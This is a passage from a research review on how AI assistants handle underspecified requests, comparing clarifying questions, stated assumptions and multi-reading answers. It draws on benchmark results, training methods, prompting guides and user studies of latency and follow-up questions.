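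Tao and colleagues also compared what the agents did at 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models all reached. Agents that searched and then asked got past the step in 93.4% of cases. Those that guessed after at most three searches succeeded in 56.5%, and those that guessed after more than three searches succeeded in 51.9%. They conclude that repeated searching instead of asking is a major cause of failure.

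These percentages don't show how much asking would help an agent that currently guesses. Agents chose when to ask and may have asked at steps where the missing detail was more obvious. Difficult steps probably also led to more searching, which could explain why heavy searchers did worse than quick guessers. The designers also made sure that each ambiguity could be settled by a single clue, a clue that a real user can't always provide. Still, the gap between asking and guessing is large and appears for every model compared.

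DiscoBench has no separate rate for needless questions, but its results show that without the reminder, 5% to 21% of questions didn't address the actual problem, depending on the model. Even after a good question, agents sometimes failed to use the reply. The share of such cases ranged from 4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 23% for MiniMax-M2.7.

### Deleting details from long tasks

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026) delete one or two details from complete instructions for long office, programming and tool-use tasks. They then run AI agents on the shortened instructions to see whether the missing details matter. This produced 285 incomplete tasks. The agents can question a simulated user who knows the deleted details and tells them to use their best judgment about everything else. Pu and colleagues argue that an agent should ask only when the expected benefit outweighs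 the burden of interrupting someone.

The table shows results for four of the five models. The first three columns cover 100 tasks that require software tools, and a model succeeds at a task if at least one of three attempts does. The last two columns give the share of attempts with questions in which another language model, acting as judge, found a needless question or a misread reply:

| Model | Attempts with a question | Success without asking | Success when able to ask | Needless questions | Misread replies |
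|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 15% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 22% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 38% | 30% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Asking more often helped on the programming tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and didn't improve, though it had started at 79%.

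On the tool tasks, none of the four regained the success rate it had with complete instructions, which was 87% to 100%. In *LHAW*, a shorter summary on the company's website, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) suggest that an early gap can lead to further errors later in the work.

Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy its user was. Across 300 attempts, it asked 124 questions when the user was a busy executive and 266 when the user was a supervisor who was present and waiting to help. Asking raised the average score for partly completed tasks by 16.7 points with the executive and 25.6 with the supervisor. The gain was about 0.13 points per question with the executive, but only about 0.06 for each of the 142 extra questions with the supervisor. This fits the idea that a model asks its most useful questions first. It also means developers can adjust how much a model asks by describing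 the user's situation.

The study's examples of missing information include "List top customers", which doesn't specify whether to rank by revenue or by number of orders. But the study focuses on tasks that an agent can't complete without the missing detail, and it excludes requests that remain valid after the deletion. Its results may not apply to the sales request, then, because an assistant can complete that request under any reading.

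### When details arrive over several turns

Asking also turns one message into a conversation, which can make the answer worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The six kinds of task included programming, database queries and maths problems. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the complete instructions at once.

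When a model got all the pieces in one message, it did about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the pieces themselves weren't the main problem. Laban and colleagues also ran each conversation several times and found that the models' best attempts got only moderately worse, while the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, attempted a full answer too early, and then kept parts of it after the user had provided the real details.

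This is a stronger reason to avoid answering early than to avoid asking. A model that asks about the baseline before it calculates anything has no earlier list of trends to carry over. But a user who corrects a stated assumption supplies a detail after the first answer, which is the situation that caused trouble. The value of 0.7 for a corrected answer may therefore be too high. If the new list keeps a trend that belongs to the old baseline, the manager may not notice.

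Newer models still seem to do worse when details arrive in a dialogue, though the evidence is indirect. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed details from 419 programming problems and tested six models. When they supplied the missing details as questions and answers, the models did much better than without them but slightly worse than with the full problem statement. The difference is small, perhaps because the models hadn't yet tried to write any code. The test doesn't repeat the 2025 experiment, so it can't show whether newer models still stick to early answers. The misread replies in the tests by Pu and colleagues suggest that some models from late 2025 had related problems.

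Users can avoid most of this by starting a new conversation with a complete request. An assistant could similarly restate the full request, including the manager's replies, before it begins the analysis.

### What simulated users can't show

A simulated user's instructions contain the correct reading, so r in the calculation above is close to 1 unless the researchers deliberately make the user unreliable. But a manager who has never considered the baseline may choose one because the assistant mentioned it first, or change her mind once she sees the list. Vague and contradictory simulated users behave more like this, but they still have a fixed reading that the model is supposed to find.

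Simulated users also don't get annoyed or leave the conversation. Pu and colleagues count questions and measure how much each one improves the result, but they leave accounting for the user's time to future work. Ta and colleagues do include a penalty, but they base it on the length of the model's text. So neither study can show whether c is closer to 0.05 or 0.5 for a real manager, and in the sales example all three limits in the first table fall within that range.

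These tests also don't measure how often people notice a stated assumption. In the example, the limit for c is 0.12 if people always notice and 0.22 if they notice half the time. Researchers could measure this by giving people answers that state an assumption that doesn't match what they meant and counting how many object.

Simulated dialogues are well suited to comparing models because every model in a test gets the same simulated user with the same information. If one model asks twice as many questions as another for the same gain, it is less efficient in that setting. The ranking might change with real people, who write less clearly than a language model and leave more out of their replies.

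### How context changed people's judgments

Human judges have a similar difficulty with underspecified requests, because they can't say which answer is better without knowing what the person wanted. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Contextualized Evaluations*. A good answer to "What book should I read next?" depends on the reader's taste, and a good answer to "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" depends on how much biology the person knows. Judges who see only the question have to guess who is asking, and two judges may guess differently.

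Malaviya and colleagues added missing context, such as the person's level of expertise, to underspecified requests as a series of follow-up questions with answers. People and language models then compared pairs of answers, either with or without seeing this context. Seeing the context sometimes reversed the ranking of two models. Judges who saw it also based fewer of their verdicts on surface features such as style.

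So some of people's verdicts on answers to underspecified requests depend on details nobody specified. If a judge compares two assistants' answers to the sales request without knowing that it is for a stock order, they may choose the better-looking list even though it has no figures per product.

When the context was changed, the models' default answers, given without context, also seemed to suit people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries better than people elsewhere. Adding the context to the prompt didn't fully correct this, because the models followed some kinds of context better than others. The contexts were synthetic and the judges had to answer from someone else's point of view, so the results are evidence of a possible bias but don't measure how badly the answers serve people elsewhere.

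The result also shows a weakness in using one set of probabilities for everyone. Suppose 60% of all users want the first reading, but in one group only 20% do. Answering on the first reading without saying so is then worth 0.68 on average but only 0.36 to that group. Asking would be better for them as long as the inconvenience subtracts less than 0.64 from the answer's value. An assistant that always picks the likeliest reading overall will repeatedly fail the same people. If it can't tell who belongs to which group, asking or at least stating the assumption gives everyone a way to get the right answer.

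### Covering several readings in one answer

An assistant can also give the answer under more than one reading. In the sales example, let each extra reading cost the manager an amount e in additional reading time. Covering the two likeliest readings is worth 0.92 − e, and covering all three is worth 1 − 2e:

| Cost of each extra reading | One reading, answered silently | Two readings | Three readings |
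|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

If each extra reading lowers the answer's value by 0.10, the third reading is no longer worth including, because it is the right one in only 10% of cases. With 32 readings, even a reduction of 0.05 for each extra one would add up to more than the answer is worth. Covering every reading is therefore practical only if there are few of them, or if most lead to the same three trends and the assistant can group them.

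The main advantage of covering several readings is that the manager doesn't have to know in advance which one she wants. She can recognise the list she needs without another exchange. An employee who sees that the comparison with the plan puts a different trend first also has a concrete reason to ask the manager which comparison to use. One danger is that someone who gets both a favourable and an unfavourable list can put only the favourable one on the slide.

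Larger models are fairly good at listing several answers at once, according to Tang and colleagues. They asked each model once for all plausible answers to each of 100 carefully checked questions, then compared its list with the valid answers the same model could give to more specific questions. GPT-5.5's lists had an average F1 of 68%, compared with 23% for the small model Qwen3-4B. But only 35% of GPT-5.5's lists matched exactly. The rest left out a valid answer, included one that wasn't on the reference list, or both. These were factual questions with short answers, and covering several readings of a sales request takes more space.

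An assistant can cover several readings briefly by giving the full list for one and a single sentence for each other reading that changes the list. This works well when the lists overlap. When two readings have no trends in common, one sentence isn't enough to present the second list properly, and the manager may spend less time answering a question than reading both lists.

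## How training and developers' instructions shape the choice to answer or ask

Even models that can recognise an underspecified request mostly answer it without asking for clarification, unless prompted to ask. Researchers usually attribute this to training on human ratings, though they repeat the explanation more often than they test it.

### How ratings could favour answers

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the sales request. One is a tidy list of three trends, and the other asks whether to rank them by revenue or by growth. The rater isn't the manager who sent the request, so she can't tell that the list uses the wrong baseline. The question is valuable because the manager's reply would lead to a better list, but the rater never sees that list. In terms of the earlier calculation, she values the silent answer at 0.68 and the question at roughly 0 instead of nearly 1.

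Training can then turn a moderate preference into a strong habit. Developers commonly use the raters' choices to build a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score. In the standard version, if raters prefer the list to the question in 80% of comparisons, the list's score is higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best compromise is

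π(answer) / π(ask) = [π₀(answer) / π₀(ask)] · e^(Δr/β)

where π₀ gives the probabilities before this training, Δr is the difference in score, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. A model that used to ask in 20% of cases starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of answering. With β = 0.5, the odds rise to 64 to 1, so it now asks in about 1.5% of cases, even though raters preferred the question in a fifth of their comparisons.

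Real training is less uniform than this, because a reward model can learn that raters like questions after some requests and dislike them after others. The effect should be weakest where any rater can see that something is missing, as when a user writes "Summarise this" but attaches nothing. It should be stronger for the sales request, where a list of three trends looks like a complete answer.

### An early statement of the explanation

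Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They also gave a second reason, that raters' preferences may differ from those of chatbot users. Raters may prefer longer answers, which cover more possibilities but take users more time to read.

Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% (over 25% in the paper's conclusion) lacked details important enough to make a good answer difficult. One person, for example, asked for places to park near 72nd Street without naming the city. GPT-4 asked clarifying questions somewhat more often when more information was missing, but it still most often answered directly.

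The researchers then measured the effects of this habit. They generated simulated users who wanted a film recommendation and had up to four requirements, only some of which appeared in the opening request. If GPT-4 asked about the others, the simulated user supplied them. The score was the average share of the requirements that the recommended films met. Asking scored zero in the first turn but led to better recommendations in the second, especially when the opening request revealed at most one requirement. Questions were also the shortest kind of reply. For the vaguest requests, direct answers were the longest, because GPT-4 added explanations and extra films.

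Herlihy and colleagues tried two remedies that don't require retraining the model. The first was an instruction to ask about any important factors the user hadn't specified, and otherwise to answer. This improved the recommendations for vague requests, although GPT-4 often asked more than three questions at once. Telling the model to consider whether it had enough information made little difference.

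The second remedy chooses an instruction for each request. A program finds the five most similar past requests, checks which type of reply worked best for them, and gives GPT-4 the matching instruction. This method did slightly better than the fixed instruction. In the experiment, the past conversations were simulated too, so the program could look up how every type of reply would have turned out, but a company's real logs record only what happened after the reply its chatbot gave.

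These experiments show that GPT-4 often answered when asking a question would have led to a better recommendation, at least for simulated users who always replied truthfully, but they don't show why. Herlihy and colleagues had no access to the ratings used to train GPT-4 or to a version of the model from before it was trained on them. They call the role of raters a conjecture in their abstract, but in their conclusion they claim to explain how the problem stems from the rating process. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on ratings of single replies and one on ratings of whole conversations, and compare how often they ask questions.

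### Rating a reply after the next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, came close to such a test. They also only speculate that single-reply ratings cause the habit, but they built an alternative in which a rater who sees a clarifying question replies to it and reads the model's answer before judging the exchange. Several raters with different readings of the request judge the same replies, and ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

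In the experiments, language models served as the raters. Each recorded answer to a question from AmbigQA or its parent collection, Natural Questions, stood for one user who expected that answer. A response's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected. If six of ten users want one answer, three want another and one wants a third, the best direct answer scores 0.6. A clarifying question can score up to 1, but only if the model uses the users' replies well.

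The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for three small models. All the models in the last three rows asked a question every time:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Learns from examples of questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Also learns from ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Also learns from the outcome one turn later | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

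The single-reply ratings, which came from an existing reward model built on more than 3.8 million comparisons, helped only a little or not at all. This supports one part of the rater explanation, that someone who sees only the clarifying question has trouble telling whether it is useful. It doesn't show that such ratings make models ask less, because here they were used only to rank one question against another.

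Some of the improvement may also come from hints in the simulated users' replies. On questions with just one recorded answer, where there should be little to clarify, asking still raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even to a clear question. But the simulated user had access to the expected answer when it replied. Although the researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, the others could easily have hinted at it.

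They also trained versions that could choose whether to ask. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, much lower than the version that always asked. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate, so it had learned fairly little from being rated by outcome about which questions people consider ambiguous. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly.

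### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average value of these continuations:

R = S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + J

S measures success at the task, the middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

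In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also removes common words, which the user hadn't asked for, and the other asks about such choices first. A language model that rated only the helpfulness of the immediate reply scored the complete program higher, while the reward based on simulated continuations was clearly higher for the question. This is what the rater explanation predicts, but it is a single example, and no human rated the replies.

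Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared them with the same model only prompted to ask questions. The trained versions performed 18.5% better on average, but this is a relative gain from a low starting point. Accuracy on difficult maths problems, for instance, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

In a test of CollabLLM with real users, 201 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and the work took 10.4% less time. This is better evidence than a simulated conversation, but the design suited an assistant that asks questions, because everyone had to exchange at least eight turns with their assistant and so couldn't save time by accepting a good first draft.

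On a separate set of labelled questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. It also did so on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

### Teaching when to ask as well as what to ask

Newer training methods are meant to reduce these needless questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. In one of their examples, someone asks for a company's operating loss carryforward without giving a year, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019.

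To score a question, their method CIGAsk measures how much the user's reply helps a second, unchanging copy of the model predict the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

A reply of "2019" should raise that probability considerably, while a reply to a vague question like "Can you tell me more?" may not change it. For the decision to ask, the model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 if it answers one without asking or asks about a clear question. It gets no bonus for answering a clear question directly. This scoring requires training data in which someone has already labelled each question as ambiguous or clear.

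The results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, show what each kind of instruction or training does to Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1 of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Prompt to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompt to choose | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Training on examples | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

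The prompts made the model ask questions largely regardless of whether it needed to. A model that had to ask about everything did worse than one that never asked. The fourth row also complicates the rater explanation, because that model never asked a clarifying question even though it had learned from example conversations that included them. That stage of training used no human ratings, so imitation alone may be enough to produce a model that always answers, although Qwen's developers may have used ratings earlier.

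Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took about 4,900 detailed, real requests to a commercial assistant and had language models remove information from them. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". Before training, a strong model that could see the missing details mapped out possible conversations. Each question in these conversations was scored on the details it would reveal and how well the conversations after it turned out, with a penalty for each turn.

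Seven models that hadn't been trained to ask clarifying questions asked about fewer than 11% of underspecified requests. After training, a Qwen model recovered missing information for over 88% of the vague requests, and the researchers report that it didn't ask too much about the complete ones. The two groups were probably easier to tell apart than requests in an office would be, because the researchers kept only the roughly 5% of original requests that were detailed enough, and the vaguest versions contain little more than a topic. The sales request is more detailed than those versions but less detailed than the complete requests.

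The benchmark also counts any answer to a vague request as the wrong decision. An assistant that gives a list and clearly states its assumption gets no credit for that at that point, so training aimed at this measure favours asking questions over other ways of handling missing details.

Other researchers reward user satisfaction more generally. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant rewarded with a simulated user's average rating across all turns of a conversation. Whether this encourages questions depends on how the simulated user rates turns that contain only a question. If it rates them low, the better answer that follows has to make up for those ratings.

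### What developers write in their prompts

A company that builds a product on a model can change how often it asks just by adding instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, written for a model that newer ones have since replaced, contains sample instructions for this purpose. They are suggestions to developers and differ with the kind of product. The last column of the table shows how an assistant would probably respond to the sales request if it followed each one:

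| Situation | Sample instruction | Likely response to the sales request |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions in general | Point out the ambiguity, then ask one to three precise questions or give two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions | A question about the baseline, or two short lists |
| Web research | Ask nothing and cover all plausible intents | A long report with several rankings |
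| Interface design | Choose the simplest valid interpretation | One list, perhaps by change in revenue |
| Long documents | Restate constraints such as the date range before answering | One list, with any period the user gave |

So when an assistant doesn't mention the baseline, the reason may be a developer's instruction as much as the model's training. The manager usually can't see that instruction. If the assistant asks her nothing, she may reasonably but mistakenly conclude that her request was clear.

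The general instruction, like OpenAI's Model Spec, allows both clarifying questions and stated assumptions, but the research instruction is much stricter. OpenAI's full example of a research prompt forbids clarifying questions at the end of the report unless the user explicitly asks for them.

This is surprising at first, because a wrong assumption wastes more work on a long task than in a quick chat. The guide doesn't explain it, but one possible reason is that a person who starts a long search wants to leave it running, and a broad report may contain what they need whichever reading they had in mind. But breadth can dilute a report, as Wen and colleagues found. A broad report also can't include the company's sales plan if only the manager has the file.

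Some of the sample instructions could conflict. OpenAI suggests a default length of three to six sentences or at most five bullet points, which leaves little room for three trends under each of two or three interpretations. It also suggests that the model check drafts of legal, financial and other sensitive answers for unstated assumptions and state them. A developer who wants a sales assistant to be brief but open about its choices could reserve one sentence for the criterion, period and baseline.

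### Asking before the work starts

Some products ask questions before they begin a larger task. According to the Czech website Volny, Mahnoor Faisal, a journalist at the technology magazine XDA, gave five deliberately vague tasks to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini over a week. She turned off their memory features so that they couldn't draw on earlier conversations.

When Faisal asked for a company website, ChatGPT immediately produced a working page based on its own assumptions about the company. Claude first asked about the business and the features it needed, then made a site for a fictional café, which she judged a better match for the task. But when she asked for help choosing between an iPad and an e-ink tablet, ChatGPT offered an interactive questionnaire, while Claude gave a practical comparison. She found that ChatGPT tended to start work on its own assumptions and then offer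 ways to adjust the result. Gemini's answers were usable but often shorter and less practical.

Volny tried only one task of each kind, without systematic repetition, and her account doesn't make clear which versions she used. The same products might have behaved differently on a second attempt. Still, the questionnaire shows that asking depends on the product's design as well as on the model. Choosing from a few buttons takes less effort than writing a reply, so a product with buttons can reasonably ask about smaller details.

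### In defence of fast answers

Many requests have an obvious reading, and critics of fast answers can underestimate how many. Someone who pastes in an error message almost certainly wants to know what it means and how to fix it. A letter in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter issue *Open Voice-to-Voice With Vision, ChatGPT Creates Emotional Bonds, Human Action in 3D* uses this example to defend "lazy prompting", sending a quick, imprecise request to see what comes back. If the result is poor, the user can add context and try again. For such a user, the first answer serves the same purpose as a clarifying question, and asking one would only slow things down.

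Needless questions also measurably slow people down. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people took longer with the model that was merely prompted to ask than with the original model, and one participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM received a similar complaint about having to repeat information. But Herlihy and colleagues cite studies of search engines and older conversation systems in which people engaged with clarifying questions, so a question doesn't automatically drive users away.

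Developers have to worry about needless questions even when a model is fairly good at deciding when to ask, because clear requests can greatly outnumber ambiguous ones. About 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous. At the rates Li and colleagues report, CIGAsk would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous questions in every 100, but also on about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary. Users who keep getting unnecessary questions may stop reading even the necessary ones carefully.

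The newsletter's defence depends on the user being able to judge the quality of the output quickly. A programmer can run the corrected code to see whether the error is gone, but a manager can't quickly check the baseline, because recalculating the trends against the plan would take about as long as the analysis she wanted to avoid.

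## Whether fast answers stop people from refining their questions: interviews, experiments and usage records

Reference librarians had to interpret vague requests long before AI assistants did. A student who asks for books on trade may need only a single import figure, but a librarian who just points to the right shelf won't learn that. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968, reprinted in 2015) describes how librarians find out what people need by talking to them, and why people seldom start with their real question.

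### How librarians negotiate a question

Taylor distinguished four levels of need. The table applies them to a manager who ends up asking for three key sales trends:

| Level | What the person has | In the sales case |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral | A real need that they haven't expressed | Unease about the northern region |
| Conscious | A rough description in their own mind | "The north looks bad, and the board will ask, or maybe it's just the season" |
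| Formalised | A clear statement of the question | "Is the north further below plan than the season explains?" |
| Compromised | The question as put to the information system | "Give me the 3 key trends in our sales" |

INFLIBNET's textbook chapter *Models of Information Seeking Behavior* describes the visceral need as a "vague sort of dissatisfaction" and the compromised need as a query worded to fit how the system is organised. Library users ask for a subject because librarians shelve books by subject. The manager asks for trends, perhaps because that is what she expects a program to find in a spreadsheet.

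A librarian hears only the compromised version and tries to work out the earlier ones. Taylor lists five things librarians try to establish: the subject, the person's motivation and personal characteristics, how the question relates to the organisation of the files, and the kind of answer the person expects. For the sales request, these would be which sales the manager means, what she needs the trends for, how much she knows about the figures, whether the ledger records sales by region, and whether she wants a slide or a report. A librarian who learned that the board was going to ask about the north could make a good guess at the criterion, period and baseline, although none of these is on Taylor's list.

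An assistant doesn't require people to compromise their questions as much as a library catalogue does. The manager could type her rambling worry about the north unedited, and it would probably be a better request than the tidy one because it mentions the region and the board.

In 1980, Nicholas Belkin hypothesized that people can't state exactly what they need because of a gap in their knowledge, which he called an "anomalous state of knowledge". For example, a manager who doesn't know that the shortfall is seasonal can't ask for seasonally adjusted figures, but she can still tell a librarian who asks why she wants the figures.

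Taylor's account draws on taped interviews with librarians and information specialists in special libraries, where people often had complex questions. The article doesn't explain how he chose the participants or analysed the interviews, and it supports its conclusions with only a few quotations. It usefully describes what skilled librarians try to do, but it can't show how often the conversation changes the question. In Taylor's account, the librarian's questions help people refine their requests, and the time this takes is incidental.

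### An assistant that asks before it writes

An assistant can ask such questions too. Tix's doctoral dissertation, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (2024), tested an assistant that asks people three questions before it writes a document for them. In a pilot study, eight people used it while Tix watched. They rated one document that took their answers into account and one that used only their original request. The average ratings were nearly identical.

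People had little use for questions like "what is the name of your organization?", because they could fill that in afterwards. But several said that other questions had made them think about their needs in a new way. Tix also noticed that even people who had rushed through the beginning slowed down to answer, sometimes writing several paragraphs.

*Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024) also describes the main study, for which Tix changed the instructions so that the model would ask more thought-provoking questions. Sixty-five people requested 71 documents, ranging from a divorce letter for a cat to an appeal for parents to join the board of a robotics club. The program chose GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Gemini at random for each request. After answering the three questions, people saw the two documents side by side, in random order and without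 being told which was which.

People preferred the document based on their answers in 41 cases and the other document in 25, and had no preference in five. Tix reports a p-value of 0.028 for this result, which is consistent with a one-sided test that looks only for an advantage from asking questions. A two-sided test of 41 against 25 gives about 0.065. When people judged which document was more useful in its current state, the result was somewhat stronger, at 40 against 22, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.03.

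Tix told the model to include "creative original insights" in the document that used the answers, but gave no such instruction for the other one. She added it because people in the pilot study had found the documents based on their answers unoriginal. Some of the preference may therefore come from the extra instruction rather than from the answers.

The exit survey is more relevant to whether people refine their questions. Of the 65 participants, 49 agreed that answering the questions had made them think about their request in ways they hadn't before. One wrote that the questions would be valuable "even if I were still writing the letter myself". Another noticed that the questions could go into the email they needed to send their supervisor. Questions like these could also help an employee who pastes a manager's request into an assistant.

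The survey recorded people's own impressions, and some participants came from computer science classes, one of which offered extra credit for taking part. Everyone answered the questions before seeing a document, so the survey can't show whether a quick first draft would have made them think just as much. Tix compared asking questions with not asking them and didn't vary how fast the assistant answered.

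### Waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

If people ask themselves fewer questions because fast answers leave them no time to think, they should ask more when the assistant is slower. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of waiting on 240 people in the United States who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person did three tasks with GPT-4o. Half had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the other half had tasks that called for advice, such as improving an email to a friend who wanted to become an artist.

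The researchers randomly assigned each person a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. During the wait, people saw a pulsing cursor and couldn't send anything else.

The length of the wait had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they edited a prompt, regenerated an answer, copied text or started a new chat. The type of task did affect how many prompts they sent. People sent an average of 6.2 new prompts for the three creative tasks and 5.1 for the three advice tasks.

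The length of the wait also affected what people thought of the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the assistant's thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. They found the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but not after 20. Trust didn't differ significantly between the waits.

The 140 people who had noticed a delay described how it had affected them. Only five of them (3.6%), all with 9-second waits, said they had used the time to reflect, plan or prepare their next prompt. Another 43 took the wait as a sign that the AI was thinking.

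Twelve people said the delays had changed how they worked with the assistant, seven of them in the 20-second group. One wrote, "I included as much information I could with the prompt", to avoid having to send another. This change in habits may matter more than what people do during the wait, because by then they have already sent the request. People who know that every answer will be slow have a reason to specify the baseline in their first request. But some of the twelve responded by sending fewer prompts, which could also mean they settled for poor answers.

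Tan and colleagues recorded the text of the prompts but report only the number sent, so their results don't show whether people who waited longer wrote more specific requests. With about 80 people for each wait time, the experiment could also easily have missed a small effect on the number of prompts.

The tasks weren't well suited to revealing forgotten questions either. Participants had all the necessary information on one screen, had no manager to consult, and faced no consequences for a poor answer. Writing a slogan also doesn't require a baseline. The study gives good reason to doubt that a short pause makes people reflect on their prompts, but it is weak evidence about what happens in an office.

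### Stored answers and busy servers

Usage records cover far more people, but they make it hard to isolate the effect of waiting. Difficult questions get long answers, which take longer to write, so people who wait longer may behave differently because their questions are harder. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) looked for delays unrelated to the question.

One study used data from compar:IA, a French government website where people send the same prompt to two anonymous models, compare the answers and can vote for the better one. From March 2026, the site stored earlier answers for reuse to save money. If a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, a random draw decided whether the visitor got the stored answer or a new one, which appeared on the screen bit by bit. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds to arrive in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new one.

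Because the draw was random, visitors who got a stored answer should on average have been no different from those who got a new one from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers checked, and the two groups were similar in, for example, the time of day they used the site and how often they had used it before. The stored and new answers were also about equally long.

In votes where the visitor picked a winner, a stored answer was 25.8 percentage points less likely to win. The researchers also found 265 texts that had received such votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared at once. These texts won 57% of the votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call them superficial or incorrect when they appeared at once. This comparison isn't fully random, but it rules out differences in wording as the explanation.

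The data don't show that instant answers discouraged further questions. The share of visitors who asked a second question was 0.8 percentage points higher for each stored answer, which appeared instantly, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +1.9. This is consistent with no effect. The test is limited because the answer next to the stored one was usually still being written, so visitors often had to wait anyway. Many prompts were also short and common, such as asking for the capital of France, and only 8.8% of visitors asked anything else.

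To study longer waits, Chen and colleagues used 324,029 conversations in which both answers were new. They measured how much longer each answer took than usual for its model and length. Because some of this extra time could still depend on the question, they also calculated how slow the same model was for other visitors that day. If it was slow for everyone, the provider was probably busy, which has little to do with what any one visitor asked.

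Other visitors' delays predicted a visitor's own delay almost one for one, with a coefficient of 0.94. When other visitors' delays were one logarithmic unit longer, or about 2.7 times as long, the share of visitors who asked a second question was about 1.8 percentage points lower. Dividing 1.8 by 0.94 gives an estimated drop of about 2 points for the same increase in a visitor's own delay. The simpler comparison, which uses all differences in speed, gives a drop of 1.8 points, or about 1.3 points for each doubling of the wait (1.8 × ln 2), from an average of 23.1%.

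The two estimates agree well, but the one based on congestion is much less certain. Its standard error is 1.0 point, so the 95% interval only just excludes zero, and it includes zero if the calculation allows for congestion that lasts several days. The method also assumes that congestion affects people only through the wait, but a busy server can slow the rest of the website too, and the models wrote slightly less reasoning text on busy days.

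The average of 1.3 points hides a large difference between moderate and very long waits. The table shows the simpler comparison, with conversations sorted by how slow the answers were for their length:

| Conversations | Median wait | Share asking a second question, compared with the fastest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest eight tenths | 10 to 40 seconds | Less than half a point of difference |
| Ninth tenth | 55 seconds | 0.9 points lower |
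| Slowest tenth | 111 seconds | 3.6 points lower |

On this site, cutting a 40-second answer to 10 seconds would probably have had little effect on follow-up questions, because people lost interest mainly when they had to wait about a minute or more.

Chen and colleagues also examined almost 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free use of ChatGPT. Slower replies again made people less likely to send another message, but most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next-fastest tenth. In a comparison of models used within the same hour, congestion had a clear effect with the older GPT-3.5 models but no detectable effect with GPT-4 and later models. The effect may therefore be small for current assistants.

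### Do instant answers crowd out questions?

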